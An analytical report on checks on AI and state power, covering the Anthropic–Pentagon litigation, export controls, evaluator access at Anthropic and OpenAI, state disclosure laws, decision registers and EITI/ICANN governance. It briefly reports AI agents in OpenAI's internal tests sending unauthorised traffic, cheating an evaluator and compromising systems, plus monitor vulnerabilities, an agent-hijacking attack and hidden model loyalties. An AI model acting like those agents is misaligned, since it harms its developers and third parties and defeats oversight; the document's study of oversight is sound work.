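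The courts disagreed about motive because the two laws are worded differently, but they also interpreted much of the same history differently. The Pentagon had kept negotiating after Anthropic criticised it in public. The D.C. Circuit took this as evidence that Anthropic's speech was not the problem. Lin inferred that officials wanted to make an example of the company and then quietly sign a contract with it.

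They also differed over how reliable Claude was. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two pieces of evidence that persuaded the appeals court: Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms. According to Lin, the agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic promptly helped to fix the problem. She also found that an unnamed executive, in a comment to a contractor, had questioned one use of Claude, and that Amodei had then assured the Pentagon the company did not object.

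Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting in Washington, argued that "manipulate" should take its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and so should cover only subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government blacklist any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions the government disliked. According to the *National Law Review*, a software company could count as a risk under that reading if it can cut off customers for not paying or send out updates.

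On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request, arguing that developers could not promise to make their products safe if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might lead to a designation (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse, arguing that the case raised no legal question of wide importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to take the case because it had overturned panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

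Both rulings apply in the meantime. Lin's injunction still blocks the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, while the Pentagon can remove Claude from its own systems and keep it out of defence contracts. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that one government win was enough to create risks for contractors. Many are unsure whether the ban on Claude in defence contracts covers, for example, accounting software that runs on it. The *National Law Review* expects some to drop Anthropic altogether out of caution, which could bring about part of the boycott that Hegseth had no legal power to order.

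### How well Anthropic and the courts checked the Pentagon

Anthropic had very little *information* about what the Pentagon was doing. It could not read the military's prompts, so it would probably have learned of a violation only from a leak or a chance remark. A contract gave it the *authority* to set limits, but not to make the Pentagon renew them. Its *capacity* was also narrow, since it could decline to sell new models but could not alter or switch off those it had already delivered.

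Anthropic was strongest on *independence*. It kept its two limits despite the threat of losing billions of dollars. The D.C. Circuit noted that the company's reported valuation had since risen above $900 billion. A smaller supplier might have given in. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment.

The courts did better in several respects. The lawsuit forced the Pentagon to produce documents that Anthropic had never seen, and they showed that its reasons were weak. Lin issued her first order 27 days after Trump's announcement, and agencies obeyed it. The appeals court was more deferential and refused in April to suspend the Pentagon's designation. It weighed what it called the "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against having judges manage military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC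 v. United States Department of War*. Courts may be least willing to intervene during emergencies, when a check on military AI matters most.

But even a complete victory in court would have protected Anthropic without restricting what the Pentagon did. Lin's order leaves the Pentagon free to buy AI from another developer and use it for any purpose Anthropic refused.

### Why rival suppliers weakened the refusal

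Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February that he had "many other vendors to choose from" who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the protections OpenAI had reportedly agreed with the Pentagon as "safety theater". One business switched from Claude to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Fortune (2026) reported that other technology companies had already been courting the administration with flattery, donations and politically connected hires.

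AI companies may be more useful for exposing government misuse of AI than for blocking it, provided they can see what their models are doing, because blocking requires every capable company to refuse and exposure requires only one to speak up. Suppose four companies could each do a job, and each had an independent 50% chance of refusing. All four would refuse, leaving the government without a supplier, only about 6% of the time. If each instead had an independent 50% chance of exposing a misuse that all four knew about, at least one would expose it about 94% of the time.

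A company's refusal to sell has more force when its product is hard to replace. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a programme to use its model Mythos to find and fix security flaws, and the government was soon discussing how to use it. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA were already deploying it. But if frontier developers are within a few months of one another, as Cotra judged, a company that refuses to sell can delay the government by only a few months. A much larger lead would give the company more leverage, but also make it harder for anyone to check the company.

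Suppliers could avoid this problem by refusing together, though an agreement between competitors might break competition law. Forethought suggests organising their researchers instead, with each personally pledging not to work on certain uses. It thinks this would avoid the competition law problem. These researchers are so highly paid that the companies would have to listen to them. Forethought's model is the Federation of American Scientists, which veterans of the wartime atomic bomb project founded in 1945 and which supported civilian control of atomic energy. Employees of OpenAI and Google have already filed court papers supporting Anthropic, but they have not committed to stopping work.

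### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes' notice, and the models were then shut down worldwide. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after setting conditions for doing so.

The government can almost certainly stop a frontier model. It also acted much faster than the courts, which had taken almost four weeks to give Anthropic its first protection from the blacklist. Such speed would be essential if a model were about to cause serious harm or give its owner a dangerous advantage. But it also means a company with a good case can lose weeks of business before a judge considers that case.

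The government's authority and information were less satisfactory. Export controls regulate what leaves a country, so they are a blunt way to decide whether a model should be available at all. Ninety minutes also gave Anthropic almost no time to correct a mistake or suggest a narrower restriction. The government was fighting Anthropic in two courts as well, which raised doubts about its independence. This does not show that the controls were retaliation, but it is a good reason to require written evidence that somebody outside the dispute can examine.

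Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block releases under a statutory process. Congress would need to decide in advance who could block a model, on what evidence, with how much notice and for how long. The company would need a way to appeal, and any emergency block would need to expire early.

The supply chain cases suggest that writing the steps into law would not be enough. Congress had already required the Pentagon to consider less drastic measures before excluding a supplier, and the law before the D.C. Circuit also normally required it to let the supplier respond first. The Pentagon did not fully follow the required steps under either law, and only one of the two courts thought this mattered. A law on releases would therefore have to specify what happens when officials skip a step, for instance that the block ends automatically.

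### Checks on government use from inside the state

AI suppliers see little of what governments do with their models, and courts usually act only after someone discovers a problem and sues. Forethought therefore wants stronger checks within the state. It notes that government contracts often forbid AI companies to keep any data, and that legislators often lack both access and technical staff. Automation could also remove the people who might refuse orders. Such refusals mattered as recently as 2024, when several South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis.

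One proposal is to log all government use of AI and treat the logs as federal records. Software would search them for suspicious activity and alert a body outside the agency using the AI, such as a congressional committee or the court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance. AI could be easier to audit than human officials, because it often writes out its reasoning and leaves records that other systems can check. The agency must not be able to edit the logs or turn them off, and the people who receive the alerts need security clearances. Even then, an agency could escape this check by secretly using a system that isn't logged.

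Forethought also wants the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to have more capacity to examine AI in national security work. Its auditors could check whether the logs were complete and whether agencies followed their own rules. They can recommend changes but cannot order an agency to stop, so their findings would matter only if Congress acted on them through budgets or legislation.

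A third safeguard would protect people in secret programmes who take their concerns to Congress. An employee can report a system that does not appear in the logs, or explain the purpose of an order that looks routine. With both logging and protected disclosure, Congress would have two separate ways to discover the same violation, although both depend on its members wanting to know. Forethought expects closer oversight when the president's opponents control Congress.

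These proposals mostly improve information. *Law-following AI* instead proposes a way to stop unlawful acts as they happen. Developers would train AI systems for government to obey the law and not simply their users' instructions. If an official told such a system to compile files on a president's political opponents, it would have to consider whether the order was legal and refuse if it was not.

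Forethought acknowledges many open questions, including which laws the AI should follow, in which settings, and how it should judge whether an action would probably break them. If the AI refused too readily, it would replace the government's legal opinions with the developer's, but if it accepted any legal memo from the president's lawyers, it would restrain nobody. A narrower rule, forbidding AI to help undermine the constitutional order, might win broader support, but it would cover fewer abuses and someone would still have to define it.

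The D.C. Circuit's ruling creates another difficulty, because a developer that chose to make its AI law-following could risk a supply chain designation if training restrictions into a model counts as manipulating it. Congress could remove that risk by requiring such training in the systems the government buys. There is precedent for setting standards for how these systems behave, since an executive order already requires AI in government to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Forethought thinks the annual defence and intelligence bills offer the best opportunity, because Congress has to pass them and can add provisions fairly easily.

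The main objection to these safeguards is that they would slow AI adoption while rival countries pressed ahead. Forethought takes this seriously and favours measures that add real protection without reducing capability much, because protecting a democracy achieves little if it then loses to a foreign power. The Pentagon made a similar argument in court, warning that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during active operations.

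The proposals vary greatly in the burden they impose. Logging happens automatically, and auditors can do their work months later, so neither has to delay a military operation. Protected disclosure imposes almost no burden until somebody has something to disclose, though it carries some risk of leaks. Law-following AI is the most likely to interfere with operations, because a mistaken refusal in combat could be disastrous. But the danger of a power grab comes mainly from surveillance and force used at home. Congress could start by requiring strict refusals for domestic uses, and rely on logs and later review for operations against foreign forces.

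## Who gets to look inside AI companies and government programmes

Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and outsiders know just as little about what a frontier developer does with models it has not released. The first sign of trouble is usually something an employee notices or a computer logs. It can lead to a check only if it reaches someone who understands it, is free to report it, and can get the attention of someone with the power to act.

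Even a company that holds all the records can be slow to understand a warning. In May 2026, OpenAI engineers noticed unauthorised network traffic from AI agents in the company's internal tests. According to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), nobody understood its wider significance until an audit in July. In the meantime, the agents cheated an evaluator and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

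An outside evaluator needs access to the models and the people who build them, funding the developer cannot cut, freedom to publish, and someone with authority who has to respond to its findings. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that evaluators often get limited access to models, little information and little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term.

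### Access to models and staff

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, says evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, including the code used for training (quoted in Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026).

Anthropic has come closest to that. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, it announced that six METR employees were working inside the company. They have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture, though Anthropic may share details of a model's architecture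 if it decides the stakes justify it. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. The agreements that OpenAI announced on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, are much narrower. Each of the four assessors has its own subject:

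- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success.
- Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which examine whether models behave as intended.
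- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

These questions are useful, but none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, as the AI commentator thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assignment was less extensive than METR had proposed.

The limits on talking to staff may matter more than the limits on documents. Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before continuing the conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that interviews matter because employees "tell you what you're missing". According to Boise State Public Radio's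 *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers who worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside safety collaboration. According to thezvi, all three have said the new terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they could discourage other employees from speaking to assessors.

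OpenAI's terms should still work well for finding accidental failures, because the company and the assessor both want to find them. They are much weaker against deliberate concealment. An executive who had planted a secret loyalty in a model could steer assessors towards a different training run and staff who knew nothing about the loyalty, without breaking any agreement.

Access is also of little use without enough time to examine the material. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site and so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, one of the researchers said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

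### Funding the developer cannot cut

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it free use of their models, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Its money comes from individual donors, philanthropies and public bodies, including the UK AI Security Institute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Anthropic therefore cannot cut METR's budget, but METR still needs Anthropic's cooperation to assess it. An evaluator may soften its findings to keep its access almost as readily as it would to keep a fee.

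Anthropic says evaluators should own no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. One of its chosen evaluators, Faculty, belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards together. That makes it hard to call Faculty's parent company financially independent of Anthropic, though Faculty may still do excellent technical work.

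Goodfire's position at OpenAI is also ambiguous. thezvi compares its role to contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could do more good on its own, which counts in its favour. But a developer that can offer to buy its assessor has an unusually powerful way to capture that assessor.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers pay into a common fund, which an independent body would use to hire evaluators. If five developers contributed equally and one left in protest at a bad report, the evaluators would lose a fifth of their income instead of all of it. A compulsory levy, like those that fund some bank supervision, would remove even that threat. Developers would also have to give up choosing their own evaluators, because they could still pick lenient ones even if they had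 no control over their pay.

### Freedom to publish

Developers have given evaluators more freedom to publish during 2026, though not steadily. From 21 July to 11 August, the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to test its system for monitoring AI agents. The researchers worked under escort, on company devices that never left the building. They found several vulnerabilities and gave OpenAI a 61-page report, but had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact that summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose its redactions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

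In September, Anthropic's Amodei said evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence". People familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict control over publication as of 5 October (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, The Indian Express). Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

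The terms METR eventually got from Anthropic are considerably better. Anthropic cannot veto its findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can object publicly without revealing what the company removed. Anthropic's newer evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the company's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

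A separate METR study of Anthropic, which began before the embedded arrangement, shows how much a company can remove even when it does not control the conclusions. METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It found that the company's models had improved since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

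Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, but METR was able to disclose this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lists which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said publishing the causes of the acceleration would show other developers how to go faster and so worsen the risks.

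McCandlish's argument is reasonable, but it means readers have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points. METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second evaluator with the same access could help by saying publicly whether it reached the same conclusions, without disclosing anything new.

METR was willing to contradict its host, Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

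OpenAI's assessors also publish their own reports, though confidential information may be redacted. OpenAI cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. However, Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

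OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. A short delay makes sense while the company fixes a security hole, but the field moves so quickly that a longer one can make a report obsolete. METR's study of Anthropic mentions three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. With a three-month delay, the public could easily learn about a dangerous model only after its successor was in use.

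### Who has to respond

An evaluator may have excellent access without anyone being required to act on its findings. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this. After METR questioned whether Anthropic had crossed its early warning threshold, McCandlish promised a report on where the company stood against its own safety policy. Both responses were constructive, but each company was free to decide how to respond.

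The commitment that AI companies signed at the White House in September calls for an independent board committee to receive the auditors' reports and make sure the company fixes the problems they identify, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. This is better than sending the findings to the team that caused the problem, but the directors still owe their positions to the company's owners.

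Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. Rosenbacke and colleagues explain that Anthropic's arrangement lacks two features of bank supervision: a bank does not choose whether to fund its supervisor, and the supervisor can move from questions to warnings to binding orders. They want each frontier developer to have an outside supervisor who could block training runs above a set amount of compute, releases of models above a set level of capability, and the use of autonomous agents outside a secure test environment. A contract could create these powers, but they expect that a developer facing an expensive stop might withdraw from it, so the supervisor's powers would eventually need to be set in law.

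Regulators also have to use their legal powers. The Swiss financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and took many smaller measures, but never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023.

The table compares the main arrangements of late 2026, including the government institutes that test models under voluntary agreements.

| What an evaluator needs | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors | US and UK government institutes |
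|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models and staff | Close to an employee's, with a few exclusions | Agreed subjects, with limits on staff contact | Whatever the developer agrees to share |
| Funding the developer cannot cut | Yes, but access depends on Anthropic | METR takes no payment; Goodfire's role resembles contract work | Yes, from public budgets |
| Freedom to publish | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly | Redactions and requests for delay; stricter limits for Transluce | Subject to agreements and official secrecy |
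| Someone who must respond | A committee of Anthropic's board, under a voluntary accord | A committee of OpenAI's board, under the same accord | No automatic duty, though governments have other powers |

### What state laws require

Three US states require some disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. The law protects developers' employees who raise concerns about serious risks, and penalties can reach $1 million per violation.

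New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum first fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The fine alone is unlikely to deter a large developer from hiding something valuable, so the law depends heavily on bad publicity and on employees who come forward.

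New York's shorter deadline would have made little difference in OpenAI's case, because a company can report an incident only after it realises one has happened. The engineers who saw strange traffic in May did not understand what it meant. Outside evaluators with access to the logs might have recognised the pattern sooner.

Illinois goes further with SB 315, which was signed in July 2026 and takes effect at the start of 2027. It requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. It is the first state law to require this, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

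A required audit differs from invited access mainly when a company does not want to be examined. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators, negotiated the terms and decided when the work would begin. A developer planning something improper could invite nobody, or end the arrangement once the questions became awkward. When an audit is a legal duty, refusing it is a violation, and the authorities can treat a missing report as a sign that something may be wrong. The same duty also applies to every company above the threshold, so careful developers are not at a disadvantage to careless ones.

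Invited evaluators may still see more. An auditor who checks once a year whether a company followed its written framework could miss several generations of models, and could approve a company that faithfully follows a weak plan. The company may also withhold anything the law does not mention. Legal duties work best as a minimum, with deeper voluntary access on top. Rosenbacke and colleagues also warn about auditors who depend on their clients. Arthur Andersen earned millions from the energy company Enron and approved its accounts, and both firms collapsed.

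Courts can force the disclosure of records that no evaluator has seen, as they did in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reports in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If the case goes ahead, the state may be able to demand internal documents and choose which employees to question.

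### Access for governments

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute both test frontier models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes some of this testing. CAISI received early access to ChatGPT Agent, which can use a computer on a person's behalf, and later tested the released version. It found two security flaws that at first looked harmless. Its experts combined them with a method for hijacking AI agents to build an attack that worked about half the time and could have let an intruder remotely control the agent's computer session. The UK institute has worked with OpenAI to test the company's safeguards against biological misuse.

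A US executive order of June 2026 provides for up to 30 days of government access to new models, which is also voluntary. Thirty days is long enough to find many security flaws but much shorter than METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic. A company that declines has to consider how the government might react, especially since export controls imposed that month showed that officials could act against a model within hours. The UK has less leverage over American companies, and its institute depends more on their goodwill.

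Government institutes have public funding and can employ people with security clearances, which makes them better suited than a nonprofit to examine dangerous capabilities. But they answer to the government, so if a president and a developer were working together, CAISI would be poorly placed to expose them. A foreign institute would be less exposed to that pressure, but it could examine the developer's systems only if the developer still let it in.

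### Secret programmes and the decision register

Almost all these tools, including embedded evaluators, state laws and government institutes, focus on companies. Few outsiders can examine what armies and intelligence agencies do with the companies' models. This is a serious gap because most of the estimated risk of extreme concentration of power involves a head of government.

As a partial remedy, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that every organisation using frontier AI for consequential decisions keep a register and make each entry before it acts. The entry would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it, whether anyone could still reverse it, and what happened afterwards. An independent supervisor would read the whole record, and the public would see a summary. Defence and intelligence programmes would have to take part too, though they could classify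 an entry's contents but not its existence.

If the register had covered decisions about suppliers, it would have helped in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Reliable dates would have shown straight away, without a lawsuit, that Hegseth announced the result before officials had written their risk assessment.

Public summaries would do less to expose a domestic surveillance programme that an agency described as "data analysis". The public would know that the programme existed and who was responsible for it, but not that it compiled files on political opponents. To be useful, each summary would have to include answers to a few fixed questions, such as whether the system analyses people inside the country and whether it can select a target without human approval. A false answer would then be a specific offence, which is easier to prove than a general abuse of power.

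Officials could also leave a programme off the register entirely. An auditor could look for missing entries by comparing the register with suppliers' lists of government contracts, much as some countries compare what mining companies say they paid with what the government says it received. This would miss an agency that trained its own models or had a complicit supplier, although chip purchases, electricity use and budgets might still reveal the programme. A whistleblower could also report a missing entry without revealing what the programme did or proving that it was illegal.

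The strongest practical objection is that a programme's existence can itself be a valuable secret. A rival state might infer from an entry naming an official and a date that a new weapon was nearly ready. Legislators could send such entries immediately to a security-cleared committee, publish only the total number, and reveal each programme's existence after a fixed period. The public would learn less, but the agency could no longer decide alone who knew about the programme. This would fail if the committee's members were all allies of the leader, so opposition parties would need guaranteed seats.

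A register also cannot stop anything by itself. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that legislatures make funding conditional on proper records, and that governments refuse to buy from suppliers that cannot say who can stop their systems. Budgets are powerful but slow, and a leader could do great harm before the next one.

The evidence for the proposal is still thin. It rests on fifty older practices, such as the flight recorder and the jury, which the paper describes as "principles, not proof", and three of its authors work on tools for reviewing decisions. A legislature could test the proposal cheaply by starting with unclassified programmes and asking auditors to look for decisions that officials had failed to record. If they found many, a register of secret programmes would need much stronger outside checks before anyone relied on it.

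## Bodies that seat governments, companies and civil society together

Evaluators and auditors are less independent if the party they examine decides who appoints them. A multi-stakeholder body tries to prevent this by giving formal seats to governments, companies and civil society, which means groups outside government and business, such as charities, unions and campaigners.

AI has few such bodies, and they are young. Two in other fields have longer records. The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) sets disclosure rules for oil, gas and mining in about 55 countries. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) coordinates the internet's names and addresses.

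### How the mining initiative divides seats and votes

EITI's articles of association (2023) create a board of 21 members. The board tries to reach consensus, but the chair can call a vote. A motion then needs 13 votes, including those of at least a third of the members from each group.

| Group | Seats | Votes needed from the group |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 9 | 3, including a third of those that apply the rules at home |
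| Companies and investors | 6 | 2 |
| Civil society | 5 | 2 |
| Chair | 1 | None |

The countries, the companies and the chair have 16 votes between them, but they cannot pass a decision unless at least two civil society members agree, so four civil society members can block any decision. Civil society members cannot pass a decision without support from any country, because all the civil society and company members plus the chair have only 12 votes.

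A members' meeting, held at least every three years, elects the board from each group's nominees. The three groups have equal voting power there, so companies can't increase theirs by signing up more companies. If 50 countries, 25 companies and 100 charities belonged, each country would have one vote, each company two and each charity half a vote.

Each country that applies the rules also has a national group that oversees the work there. In Germany, according to D-EITI, government, business and civil society each appoint five representatives, and no two sides can outvote the third.

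Control of the agenda can matter as much as votes. EITI (2023) lets any member of these national groups raise an issue, and requires advance notice of meetings and published minutes. In practice, some civil society representatives have received their invitations too late to influence the agenda, according to research cited in Fenton Villar's *An assessment of the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI)*. The Institute for Multi-Stakeholder Initiative Integrity complained that governments could choose the members of the national groups and so appoint friendly ones. The current rules give each stakeholder group the right to appoint its own representatives.

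The EITI board's main power over a country is to suspend or expel it. In June 2026 it refused to delay Nigeria's next assessment by 12 months, according to ThisDay's *Nigeria Risks EITI Sanction as Board Declines 12-month Validation Extension Request* (2026). Nigeria had been told in an earlier assessment to fix problems, including some with its disclosure of contracts and companies' real owners. The board has also placed Tanzania and Madagascar under enhanced scrutiny, according to EITI.

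Expulsion hurts a government that wants aid, investment or a better reputation, but does little to one willing to leave. Azerbaijan withdrew from the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative in 2017, after the initiative's board suspended it over restrictions on civil society, and the United States stopped applying the initiative's rules at home the same year.

### Comparing what companies paid with what governments received

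EITI became known for two-sided reporting. Companies report what they paid a government, the government reports what it received, and an independent party compares the two. Here is a simplified example with invented figures, in millions of dollars:

| | Company says it paid | Government says it received | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Company B | 50 | 42 | 8 |
| Company C | 20 | 23 | −3 |
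| Total | 150 | 145 | 5 |

The totals differ by only 5 million because two larger discrepancies partly cancel out. The rules require figures for each company, project and type of payment so that such discrepancies are visible. The independent party would next ask Company B for its receipts and the treasury for its bank records. Suppose B paid 6 million of the missing 8 million on 30 December and the treasury recorded it in January. That leaves 2 million unexplained and a specific payment to investigate. Company C may simply have forgotten to report a licence fee.

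This method can find large sums. Fenton Villar cites a report that company and government disclosures in Nigeria uncovered nearly $10 billion in missing taxes and royalties.

But the comparison finds only disagreements. If Company B should have paid 60 under a fair contract, both sides can truthfully report 50 and the records will match. They will also match if a company and an official agree to leave the same payment out. A bribe paid into a private account appears in neither set of records. EITI has tried to close some of these gaps by requiring countries to publish new contracts and encouraging public registers of companies' owners.

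The rules have also moved away from a full comparison every year. A national group now chooses from several approved ways of checking the data, with more emphasis on ordinary independent audits. It can sometimes let only one side report, which saves work where the accounts are already reliable but loses the main advantage of two-sided reporting, that both sides would have to lie to produce a false figure. The figures can also be almost two years old when they are published.

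### Whether the mining initiative has reduced corruption

Studies disagree about EITI's effect on corruption, and many find no effect. The effect is hard to measure partly because countries choose whether to join. *Extractive Industries and Corruption* found that poor countries and countries with a reputation for corruption were more likely to join, so simply comparing members with non-members would make the initiative look harmful. Such a comparison can also make it look more effective than it is, because a government that already intends to fight corruption may join as part of its plans. The study found no improvement in members' corruption scores.

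Fenton Villar reached a more favourable conclusion by comparing how perceived corruption changed between 2002 and 2016 in 78 developing countries, 33 of which had committed to EITI. If members' average corruption score had fallen from 60 to 54 and non-members' from 55 to 53, for example, the estimated effect would be the difference between the two falls, 4 points. Fenton Villar also gave more weight to non-members that had resembled the members in 2002 in income, aid, press freedom and other respects. Perceived corruption fell significantly more among members, especially the 21 that had fully complied with the rules.

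The weighting can correct only for measured differences, so it cannot easily separate the effect of joining from the effect of having a government that wants reform. This problem particularly affects the result for compliant countries, because compliance took more than five years on average and less committed governments may have given up.

López-Cazar, Papyrakis and Pellegrini (2020), in *The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) and corruption in Latin America*, studied Colombia, Guatemala, Honduras, Peru, and Trinidad and Tobago. For each country, they built a "synthetic" comparison, a weighted mix of other countries whose corruption scores had followed the same path before the country joined EITI. If the country then did better than the mix, EITI might be the reason. In most cases they found no significant effect or a slight worsening. The clearest exception was Trinidad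 and Tobago, where corruption among public officials declined after the country became a candidate for membership.

Fenton Villar argues that some earlier studies missed an improvement because they used corruption indices whose scale changes from year to year. This cannot explain all the null results, because *Transparently corrupt?*, a conference paper on low-income countries, used an index that is comparable over time and still found no evidence of a fall in corruption.

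Nearly all these studies measure perceptions of corruption, which can change before behaviour does. López-Cazar and colleagues cite a study in which perceived corruption in Zambia fell between the government's promise to join and its acceptance as a candidate. Zambia had barely begun to disclose information under the scheme by then, so the announcement itself may have improved the country's image.

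The evidence on disclosure and institutions is somewhat better. *Which Transparency Matters?* found that data transparency improved immediately after countries joined EITI, though López-Cazar and colleagues note that it found no significant effect on corruption. *Corruption and the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative* cites a 2014 study by Caitlin Corrigan, which found that mineral wealth did less damage to government effectiveness and the rule of law in member countries. Giving each group a seat and requiring disclosure can evidently get information published, but whether anyone then loses a job or goes to prison depends on courts, journalists and voters, whom EITI does not control.

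### ICANN's power to overrule its board

Until 2016, ICANN ran some of the internet's central functions under a contract with the US government, which could decline to renew it. When the contract ended, ICANN's community needed another way to restrain the board. The Empowered Community, a separate legal association of five bodies, serves this purpose. The bodies represent the regional registries that hand out internet addresses, the managers of country domains such as .de, the businesses and other groups concerned with generic domains such as .com, ordinary internet users, and governments.

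According to BTW Media's *The empowered community that is not a member*, ICANN's Empowered Community can reject budgets, plans and changes to the bylaws, and remove directors other than the president. It can go to court if ICANN refuses to comply. Each of its five bodies may support a proposal, object or abstain.

| Action | Bodies that must support it | Objections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Reject a budget or plan | 4 of 5 | 1 |
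| Reject an ordinary bylaw change | 3 of 5 | 1 |
| Approve a change to a fundamental bylaw | 3 of 5 | 1 |
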